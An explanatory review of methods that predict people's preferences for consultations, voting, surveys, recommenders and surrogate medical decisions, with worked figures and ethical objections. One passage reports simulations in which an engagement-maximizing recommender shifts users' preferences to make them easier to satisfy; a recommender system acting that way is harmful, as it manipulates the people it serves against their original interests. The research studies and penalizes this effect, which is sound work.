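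Finally, pooling all the consultations can hide a relationship between accuracy and distortion. Consultations may differ in how easy it is to predict votes and to preserve approval rates, whatever the method. Within a single consultation, more accurate methods might distort the results less. Still, the most accurate method ranked only fifth or sixth on the other measures. That finding doesn't depend on the pooled calculation, and it is enough to show that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a method.

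### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors

Some decisions require ranking several options, and the effect of prediction errors then depends on how the votes are combined. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied this for a nonprofit that decides which organization receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each chose between about 100 pairs of possible recipients. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person that ranks the possible recipients whenever a new donation arrives. The models predicted about 90 percent of paired choices correctly.

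The researchers wanted a voting rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with real ones, and found that the Borda count does. With five options, each voter gives 4 points to their favorite, 3 to their second choice and so on down to 0, and the option with the most points wins.

Their proof relies on a particular assumption about errors, known as the Mallows model. Each voter has their own true ranking, and the probability of predicting any given ranking shrinks with *d*, the number of pairs that it puts in the wrong order:

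$$P(\text{predicted ranking}) \propto \varphi^{d}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

If φ is 0.25, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking a quarter as likely. The model then reverses two of a voter's neighboring options 20 percent of the time, but rarely reverses their first and last choices.

Under this assumption, Kahng and colleagues prove that if one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that predictions reverse their order is at most ε^*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Requiring a larger lead can make ε as small as desired. The lead needed for a given ε depends on the predictions' accuracy but not on the number of voters, so this limit shrinks exponentially as more people take part. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals happened mainly between options with similar scores.

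Majority-consistent rules, by contrast, always return the majority's order when there is a clear one, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank five options in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the other 45 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other option by 55 votes to 45.

If a model predicts the rankings with φ at 0.25, it reverses A and B for about 11 of the 55 voters, because they rank the two next to each other. It almost never reverses them for the other 45, who rank A and B at opposite ends. A's support against B falls to about 44 or 45, and B wins. Adding voters in the same proportions would make this mistake more certain. Kahng and colleagues prove that for any amount of such noise and any number of options from three up, there are electorates in which every majority is substantial and a majority-consistent rule will still almost certainly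 give the wrong ranking.

The Borda count avoids the mistake in this example because B wins whether the votes are real or predicted. With the real rankings, B has 345 points and A has 220. A loses both times even though 55 percent of voters rank it first, so people who think a majority's favorite should win still have reason to object to the rule.

The theorem also assumes that errors in different voters' rankings are independent, so they tend to cancel out. Language models often make the same mistake about many people. If a model ranks an option one place too low for everyone, the option's average Borda score falls by one point, and adding more voters doesn't correct the error. The digital twins were too alike and shared political leanings, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

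Majority-consistent rules are already used with predicted rankings. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024, writes statements intended to win agreement from a group, then predicts how each member would rank them. Revel and Pénigaud explain that it uses the Schulze method to combine these rankings, partly because that method prevents near-identical statements from distorting the result. Kahng and colleagues list the Schulze method among the majority-consistent rules. Their theorem shows that bad cases exist but not how often they arise in the Habermas Machine. Participants also rank the top four statements themselves, so any damage is limited to the choice of those four.

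### Statements chosen by predicted approval

In a similar approach called generative social choice, software writes several statements to represent different parts of a population. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a mathematical guarantee. To represent 100 people with five statements, its procedure looks for a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, then repeats the process with the other 80.

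If the predicted ratings and the generated statements were perfect, the result would satisfy a property called balanced justified representation. No group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, such as "excellent", while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has proposed, so the procedure needs predictions.

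Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with 100 Americans who had written about abortion and rated five statements from 0 to 6. They gave GPT-4o each person's written answers and four of the ratings, and it predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. When two people rated the same statement differently, the predictions ordered their ratings correctly 83.3 percent of the time, so they reflected differences between people as well as the popularity of each statement.

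They then asked 100 other people to rate the five final statements and matched 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A simpler method did almost as well. When GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements directly, without predicting any individual ratings, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings.

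The guarantee was harder to check, because nobody can ask people to rate every possible statement. Fish and colleagues looked for groups whose members would all have been better represented by a statement from the competing set. The largest such group had five people when the researchers tested their own statements and nine when they tested GPT-4o's, while a violation of the guarantee would need 20.

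A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), examines how imperfect predictions weaken the guarantee. If each predicted rating can be off by β points, and the software's statements can fall δ points short of the best possible ones, no procedure that relies on them can guarantee representation to within less than 2β + δ points. With predictions off by up to one point and perfectly written statements, a group large enough to deserve its own statement could still end up two points worse off than necessary, which on a scale from 0 to 6 could be the difference between "exceptionally" and "very well".

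### Whether there is a collective will to predict

Revel and Pénigaud have a more basic objection to completing what they call the "will matrix". They argue that a group has no single will independent of the method used to find it. The same rankings can produce different winners under different voting rules, as they did with A and B. People's preferences also depend on the circumstances in which they express them, such as whether a vote is public or secret. Better predictions would not remove either problem. Revel and Pénigaud compare the results of these systems to a compass, which helps a group find its way but doesn't prescribe a route, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

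They also criticize most existing methods for inferring people's preferences without giving people much chance to reconsider them. They propose "AI Reflectors" instead, in which a language model would discuss an issue with each person and then summarize everyone's considered views, possibly without a matrix. The abortion study gives this idea some support, since the small difference between 84 and 78 people suggests that a direct summary can represent people nearly as well.

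But a summary without predicted votes is harder to check. Revel and Pénigaud themselves rate AI Reflectors as not interpretable and generative social choice as somewhat interpretable. If a matrix puts support for a statement at 60 percent among rural participants, researchers can check the figure by asking some of them. It is much less clear what would make a summary such as "many rural participants were open to the idea" wrong. Results based on predicted votes do depend on the voting rule, but so do election results, and few people consider elections meaningless for that reason.

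Fish and colleagues answer worries about binding use with a procedure they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the generated statements and on ones that other participants wrote. The group would adopt the generated statements only if the votes revealed no large subgroup that the statements failed to represent. The Remesh trials on rules for AI assistants also ended with direct votes, in which 75 to 81 percent of all participants and at least 70 percent of every demographic group supported the final policies.

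A final vote protects people from a policy they would reject, but it gives less protection to ideas left off the ballot because the software underestimated their support. Fish and colleagues' version partly addresses this by including participants' own statements, but a large consultation would again produce too many statements for everyone to vote on.

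## When should a system ask instead of guess?

A large consultation contains more statements than anyone can read, so the platform has to choose which ones to show each participant. If it chooses them by predicted votes, its predictions also determine which votes it collects. Suppose it shows each person three statements about farming and drops the subject if they support none of them. Someone who would support 40 percent of such statements has a 22 percent chance of rejecting the first three. The model then predicts that this person dislikes proposals about farming, and the platform stops showing them, so it never collects the votes that would have corrected the prediction.

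If the platform wrongly infers that someone has an interest, later votes correct the mistake. Someone who would support only 10 percent of the statements has a 27 percent chance of supporting at least one of the first three, but the platform will then show them more of these statements and collect more votes against. The lasting errors are therefore mostly interests the platform has missed. Testing the model on held-out votes won't reveal these errors, because people vote only on statements they have seen.

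This may not matter much for a film service. Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues point out in *Knowing What to Ask* that a recommender only has to find a few items someone will like, so it doesn't need to learn which of two disliked items is worse. But a system that predicts survey answers has to predict disagreement as accurately as agreement.

### Evidence from a video platform and from simulations

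An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that such gaps exist in practice. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night use, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

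Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and had shown them too few to find out. In their view, these users' reactions to the reminder supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the increase, because the researchers inferred it from changes in what people saw and watched.

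The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the 2.18 percent increase is an average over the whole treatment group, people who saw a reminder only because of the boost must have increased their use by about 13 percent, which is a lot for a clip that generally lasted under 30 seconds. Even if the system did learn what people would watch at 3 a.m., they might not have endorsed that choice the next morning.

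In a simulation, researchers know everyone's real preferences, so they can measure the harm done when a recommender learns from choices it has already influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 people with fixed preferences and compared several recommenders, including matrix factorization, with an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each person. When a recommender learned from people's choices only once, those choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. When it learned again after every round, people's choices became more and more alike without a matching gain in value. People who benefited less generally chose more of the same items as their nearest neighbor. Chaney and colleagues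 also warn that tests on data from a platform that already uses a recommender favor models similar to that recommender.

A newer simulation suggests that recommenders don't cause all of the narrowing. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, then retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. Each simulated person's consumption became more concentrated on a few items over time, however often they followed the recommendations. This happened even when they never followed them, so part of the narrowing apparently came from how the simulated people chose by themselves. Four fifths of the items these simulated people considered were already popular, either with them or with everyone.

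The recommenders' own effect was clearer in how alike people's choices became. With the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between people's purchases when everyone always followed the recommendations, compared with when nobody did. With the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15 percent.

### When the system changes what people want

A system can also make its predictions come true by changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed how in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where they simulated people whose preferences were directions on a circle. These preferences gradually moved towards ones that the recommendations would satisfy more easily. The simulated people chose more consistently in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from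 them there.

One recommender maximized engagement at each step, and another learned by trial and error to maximize it over the whole interaction. The second moved people's preferences far from where they started and made them more alike, and the first did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows the total value of the items people chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
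|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when people's choices were judged by the preferences they had at the time, but the same choices were worth about nothing when judged by the preferences they started with. The version in the last row also had to choose items that would suit both people's original preferences and the ones they would have developed if they had seen random items. This largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

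The simulation was deliberately designed so that shifting preferences would pay off, so it shows that the problem is possible, but not that real platforms cause it. The penalty also applies to any large departure from the two reference points, even when people change their minds for good reasons.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect a platform's influence on the votes it predicts. If a platform both predicts people's votes and chooses which arguments they read, its accuracy could rise because the arguments made people more predictable. Comparing these people with participants who read a random selection of arguments would help to detect this influence.

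### Choosing the most informative question

Direct questions can fill the gaps, but people will answer only a few, so the system should choose ones that reveal a lot. In a model with one latent factor, the variance measures how uncertain the model is about a person's position. An answer reduces it as follows:

$$\text{new variance} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\text{old variance}} + \dfrac{\text{weight}^2}{\text{noise variance}}}$$

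The weight is the item's factor, which determines how strongly the answer depends on the person's position. The noise is everything else that affects the answer. If the old variance and the noise variance are both 1, a question with a weight of 2 reduces the variance to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A question with a weight of 0.5 reduces it only to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because the answer mostly reflects noise.

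With several factors, the best question also depends on what the system has already asked. Suppose two unrelated factors each have a variance of 1, and the first question reduces one of them to 0.2, which brings the total variance to 1.2. Another question with a weight of 2 on the same factor would lower the total only to 1.11, while a question with a weight of 1 on the other factor would lower it to 0.7.

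Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to the 2016 election survey they had factorized. It put a question about repealing the Affordable Care Act first, then questions about abortion, the environment and immigration. Five questions chosen this way predicted the other answers about as well as ten random ones. The advantage disappeared once people had answered two thirds of the survey, and it was always small for opinions about crime and the economy.

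The formula doesn't include the person's answer, so everyone gets the same questions in the same order. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues used a model designed for answers with a few ordered options. In that model, each answer affects which question is most informative next. The second version's prediction errors fell faster, although some of its predictions were more biased.

Lewenberg and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which aims to locate the person on the factors, on 1,500 Americans' responses to 56 political statements. It made more errors than a rule that chose the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the remaining answers. Asking the question with the most uncertain answer did almost as well as the second rule and needed much less computing.

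Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Lewenberg and colleagues counted errors only on questions they had not yet asked, so asking a hard question removed it from the test. This helps when the goal is to complete a fixed questionnaire, because it leaves one less hard answer to guess. A good estimate of the person's factors may be more useful for predicting answers to future questions.

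Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on real Facebook users in four countries. They randomly assigned about 4,200 people to each of three versions of a 33-question survey. The algorithm chose the order of the questions in one version, a survey expert chose it in another, and the third was in random order. After one question, the algorithm's order gave better predictions than the other two for some of the other questions. The other two orders began to catch up after five questions.

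But more people dropped out when the algorithm chose the order, starting with the first question. Respondents often skipped three of its first four questions, possibly because those questions were controversial. A model can learn a lot about people from their answers to a question on which they strongly disagree, but they may prefer not to answer it. The expert's order kept the most people over the first half of the survey.

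A better rule would account for the people who leave when they see a question. Suppose 30 percent leave when they see the question with a weight of 2. The variance stays at 1 for those people, so it averages 0.44 over everyone. A question with a weight of 1.5 that drives away only 5 percent gives an average of 0.34, so it is the better choice. If people leave because of what they would have answered, the remaining answers will also be biased.

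### Choosing whom to ask as well

In a group, the system can also save effort by asking only some of the people. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines two models to do this. A language model trained on earlier survey answers simulates replies to each possible question and estimates which question would most reduce uncertainty about everyone's views on a set of target questions. A neural network then groups people into clusters, using their demographic groups and previous answers. The system asks the person at the center of each cluster and predicts everyone else's answer. It treats these predictions as real answers when it chooses the next question.

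Ding and colleagues trained the models on people from the American South and tested them on people from the West. In an election survey where a tenth of the people answered each question, accuracy on the target questions was 17.1 percent higher than with the best alternative after one question and 12.6 percent higher after four. These improvements are relative, so on an accuracy of 45 percent, for example, a 12.6 percent improvement is less than six percentage points.

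Asking more people improved accuracy only slightly overall. In one comparison, accuracy after four questions was 48.8 percent when a tenth of the people answered and 50.7 percent when half did. For the 5 percent of people whose real answers helped the model most, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 56.1 percent. Some of that larger gain is due to how the researchers chose this group, since they selected people by how much real answers improved the model's predictions for them.

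The tests used recorded answers, so the system always got a reply. In a live survey, some people would refuse or drop out, as some did on Facebook. Treating predictions as answers also brings back part of the original loop, because a wrong guess about someone affects which questions the system asks next. Ding and colleagues tried having the language model fill in each person's answers separately, without the network, but this did not reliably help.

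### Acting only on confident predictions

Another approach, called abstention, is to act on confident predictions and ask about the rest. How confident the system needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a question takes someone one minute to answer, while a wrong guess takes them ten minutes to undo. At 90 percent confidence, guessing takes up one minute of their time on average, the same as asking, so the system should guess only above that level.

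This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its predictions are right. If predictions made with 95 percent confidence are right only 80 percent of the time, each guess wastes two minutes on average, twice as long as asking takes.

To check calibration, researchers group predictions by their stated probability and count how many in each group come true. Other measures, such as the Brier score, are poor substitutes. A Brier score can improve because the model separates supporters from opponents better, even if its 90 percent predictions still come true less than 90 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues report that their method's Brier scores followed much the same pattern as its accuracy, but that doesn't show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

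*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* reports that language models can't reliably tell when someone's stated preferences leave a question open. If that's right, abstaining is even harder for them.

A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about some people. Suppose it makes one prediction for each of 1,000 people, all with 90 percent confidence. It is right for 92 percent of the 900 people with common combinations of views, but only 72 percent of the 100 people with unusual combinations, such as the religious socialist in the earlier example. In total, 900 predictions are correct, so the model looks calibrated. The system would still guess the religious socialist's views without asking her, so it would never get the answers it needs to correct its mistakes.

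Random checks can reveal when a model is overconfident. A platform could question 200 people chosen at random from those whose answers the model predicts with 95 percent confidence. If that confidence is accurate, about 10 predictions should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the platform should ask more often.

### Correcting a total with a random sample

Random checks can also correct a predicted total. Suppose a model predicts that 62 percent of participants support a proposal. The platform asks a random sample and finds that 51 percent of them do, although the model had predicted 60 percent for the same people. It overestimated support in the sample by nine points, so the best guess is that it did the same for everyone:

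$$62 + (51 - 60) = 53$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The result is higher than the 51 percent in the sample because the model predicts that the sample, by chance, has a slightly smaller share of supporters than the whole group.

How much the predictions help depends on how often they are right. Suppose the sample has 400 people, and for every 100 of them, the model mistakes 15 opponents for supporters and 6 supporters for opponents. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the sample alone, which is like adding 95 people to the sample. If the model instead mistook 22 opponents for supporters and 13 supporters for opponents, the margin would be 5.7 points, and the platform would do better to ignore the predictions.

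The sample also has to be random. The people at the centers of Ding and colleagues' clusters are not a random sample, so the model's average error may be different for them than for everyone else. People who refuse to answer cause a similar problem. But a consultation may not need extra votes. The consultation on the future of Europe, for example, collected about 204 votes per statement. If the platform had randomly chosen who voted on each statement, and the model were as accurate as in the first example, the platform could have used those votes to estimate support for each statement to within about six points. But for a group with only 20 people in the sample, the margin would be about 20 points.

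The correction can't repair individual predictions, because it shows how many are wrong but not which ones. If the model counts 620 of 1,000 people outside the sample as supporters, the platform could match the corrected estimate of 53 percent by picking 90 of the 620 at random and counting them as opponents. But if the errors follow the pattern in the first example, only a quarter of the predicted supporters are opponents, so this would fix about 22 predictions and make about 68 correct ones wrong.

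## May a predicted preference stand in for a person's own answer?

Many wrong predictions about individuals are acceptable in a public consultation if the total is right, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient has to get one person's wishes right and can't ask. The doctor usually turns to a surrogate, often a close relative, who should try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and the normative claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

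### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Relatives often mispredict which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined emergencies, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin.

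Discussing the patient's wishes in advance didn't help in these studies, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate.

Even a high score may reflect little knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered what the patient would want after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96 percent of surrogates predicted correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce:

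$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The surrogates also predicted "yes" for 195 patients. If they had picked those 195 at random, they would have been right 95.1 percent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. It was lower in the study's other three scenarios.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no personal information about the patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, since polls suggest that most Americans feel this way. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, about the same as the surrogates' 78.4 percent. Surrogates are usually right 68 percent of the time, and probably did better here because the scenarios were easier. The comparison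 favors the rule because it left out health states for which no polling data existed.

### From survey data to a patient's own words

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations and record details such as their age, religion, education and attitudes. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from the answers of people with similar characteristics.

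Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor called P4 that would use a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Demographic data alone might suggest that most young women like S would refuse it, while her own writing might give P4 evidence that she would accept it. P4 would also estimate how strongly she held this preference and how involved she would want her family to be.

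Nobody has formally tested a full P4. The closest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging. The researchers trained one model on demographic details, another on information hospitals are likely to have, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best score was 70.6 percent. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 percent did, always predicting "yes" would score within six points of the best model.

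In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it correctly predicted 70.5 percent of another 20. In a separate experiment, it scored 53 percent with five examples and 64 percent with ten, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 50 patients were artificial, generated from real patients' answers, so the test shows that GPT-4 can learn a pattern of trade-offs but not that it can predict a real patient's decision.

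Putting a person's choices in a prompt doesn't always help a language model predict their other choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82 percent of that person's other choices when the person had to pick one of the two patients. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

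*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites an interview study in which a language model supposedly predicted people's preferences and values with about 85 percent accuracy. That figure appears to be the normalized accuracy of Park and colleagues' digital twins, a measure that overstates how much information about individuals the twins captured. The later tests of twins on unfamiliar topics give more reason for caution, because few people write much in their emails about treatments such as feeding tubes.

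NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. This is the developers' own figure, and it means little without a comparison with simpler methods. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reported that no hospital had yet used an AI surrogate, although one researcher was planning a US pilot.

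### Delegates that vote or argue for someone

Some researchers want to build similar systems for people who can speak for themselves but don't have time to consider every issue. In a representative democracy, a voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's environmental policy has to choose one party's whole platform. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, 2024) suggest that citizens could instead train personal software agents to represent them on each proposal.

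The researchers used data from 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They trained several language models on data from half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. The most accurate model, Llama-2 7B, got 76.7 percent right. The models generally did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's.

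These models were not yet personal delegates, however, because they had no data on the choices of people in the test half. The prompts described a participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, so the models would have predicted the same vote for two people with the same profile. The bundle rule is also easy to beat because it ignores how popular each proposal is.

All six main models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for others. This was true even when Gudiño and colleagues trained them on equal numbers from each group. The evidence is better for using predictions to estimate a group's overall preferences, since adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a more accurate picture of what all 267 volunteers preferred. The chapter version, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents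 for Augmented Democracy* (2026), reaches the same conclusions.

A delegate could also take part in a discussion. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted a statement they might all accept, each person criticized it, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other language models to stand in for individual participants and report that this is feasible.

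They argue that a good representative doesn't have to copy someone's words, as long as the group's decision would be equally good for everyone involved. They measure how far a set of delegates falls short of this:

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\text{outcome with the people})],\ \mathbb{E}[Q(\text{outcome with the delegates})]\big)$$

Here τ is the procedure that turns contributions into a decision, *Q* is the outcome's value to each participant, and *L* measures the difference between the two sets of values. The maximum means the delegates have to do well under every procedure and every set of values the researchers consider.

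Suppose three people would rate the final statement 6, 5 and 4 if they all took part, but the ratings become 6, 5 and 2 when a delegate replaces the third person. If *L* is the largest difference between corresponding ratings, the delegate falls two points short, however well it imitates her style. Another delegate could raise objections she would never have made and still be a perfect representative by this definition, provided the ratings stayed at 6, 5 and 4. She might reasonably not want those arguments attributed to her.

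### A correct prediction is not permission

A prediction is evidence of what someone would decide, but acting in their name also requires authority. Even if a model could predict a citizen's vote with 99 percent accuracy, election officials couldn't count the prediction as a vote, because a ballot counts only if the voter casts it. Similarly, knowing that a friend would probably lend you her car doesn't mean she has lent it to you.

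Defenders can reply that this authority may come from somewhere else. A patient can appoint a surrogate, or the law can designate a relative, and the prediction then serves as advice to that person. Earp and colleagues mostly defend the P4 in this role. A voter could also appoint a software delegate in advance, much as shareholders appoint proxies. The delegate's authority would then come from the appointment, regardless of how accurate the delegate was. Shalowitz and colleagues also mention the more radical option of replacing the surrogate with the prediction, and the objection applies more directly there.

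People seem to care who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine treatment decisions. A more accurate predictor might therefore change few decisions, even in hospitals that require surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen.

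Patients may also have preferences about how decisions are made for them. Someone might want their spouse to decide, even if a computer would predict their choices more accurately. Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could predict this preference too. But if predicting a patient's choice doesn't authorize anyone to act on it, then predicting that the patient would have agreed to the use of a P4 doesn't authorize anyone to use one.

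### Treating a person as an example of a type

Even an accurate prediction may seem disrespectful if it is based on other people's preferences. On a strict version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, decisions for a patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account. S might have refused tube feeding because of her faith or because of what she saw happen to her grandmother, but probably not because most women her age would refuse it.

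The P4 is partly a response to this objection, but Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails. If S once wrote to a friend about feeding tubes, her family can read the message and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. Training a model on the message removes this context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on general patterns from its original training text, though its answer seems specific to her. Marchegiani would use AI only to search a patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

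Search is probably a better tool than a predictor when a person has left clear statements. Earp and colleagues' example of a useful explanation from a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is a dated email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive in a certain condition. A search could find that email without the risk of inventing it.

But Marchegiani's two cases leave out much of what makes preference inference work. Someone may have answered a hundred questions about risk, religion, independence and family without mentioning feeding tubes. No single answer settles the matter, but together they could make one choice more likely. Marchegiani would call this a population-level correlation, since other people's answers show how the topics are connected. But relatives also rely on what they know about people in general, so a ban on such reasoning would exclude many of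 their guesses too. For honesty, a system could show relevant quotations where they exist and label everything else as a statistical estimate.

The objection is stronger when the patterns are less reliable for some groups. Digital twins can rely on stereotypes, and medical records may add to the problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, reflecting cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. When there is no order, a model can't easily distinguish a patient who wanted resuscitation from one who never discussed it with a doctor they trusted.

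### When there may be no answer to predict

People may form their preferences on unfamiliar questions partly while answering them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this in experiments with gambles, starting in the early 1970s. When people choose between, for example, a ticket with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and one with a 10 percent chance of winning $85, many take the safer ticket. But when they state the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one.

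A model could predict both answers correctly without showing which ticket the person really prefers. Similarly, a patient might refuse a treatment when one doctor describes the burdens and accept it when another describes the chance of survival. If both answers are genuine, a system that predicts only one of them is choosing between them on the patient's behalf.

This problem affects some questions more than others. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions for 40 years has a view that can be predicted however the question is worded. For less settled questions, a system could predict the answer under several reasonable descriptions and report when the predictions conflict. The family would then know that the system had not found a clear preference. That is more useful than a single confident answer, but they would still have to make the decision themselves.

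### When people change their minds

A preference may also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients made unpredictable changes to their preferences about end-of-life care. Suppose a model identifies people's earlier yes-or-no preference with 80 percent accuracy, and 30 percent of people have since switched. If its mistakes are unrelated to the switches, it will be right about their current preference only 62 percent of the time:

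$$(0.8 \times 0.7) + (0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.62$$

The second part of the sum comes from people whose earlier preference the model got wrong but who then changed their minds.

Relatives' memories and written instructions also go out of date. Earp and colleagues argue in their 2026 reply that a P4 could do better because it could include material from the past few weeks, while written instructions may be years old. Recent material would help with changes that happened before the illness, but it can't show how someone would adapt to a disability they have never experienced.

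A recovered patient can't settle whether the prediction was right either, because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, the illness may have changed what the patient wants. Researchers can compare predictions with healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, or with the answers of people about to lose capacity, but neither test fully reproduces the real decision.

### Compared with what?

Earp and colleagues' most persuasive reply to nearly all of these objections is that somebody has to decide anyway. Relatives guess badly, find the responsibility distressing, and sometimes disagree with one another, as S's did. Some patients have no relatives, and for them even a prediction no more accurate than an average surrogate's could let whoever decides take some account of their own preferences.

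It is unclear how much a predictor would ease the burden on relatives. It might reassure a daughter that she isn't deciding alone. But Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that it would make her task more emotionally complicated. If the model predicts that her father would refuse treatment and she believes he would accept it, she has to deal with that disagreement too.

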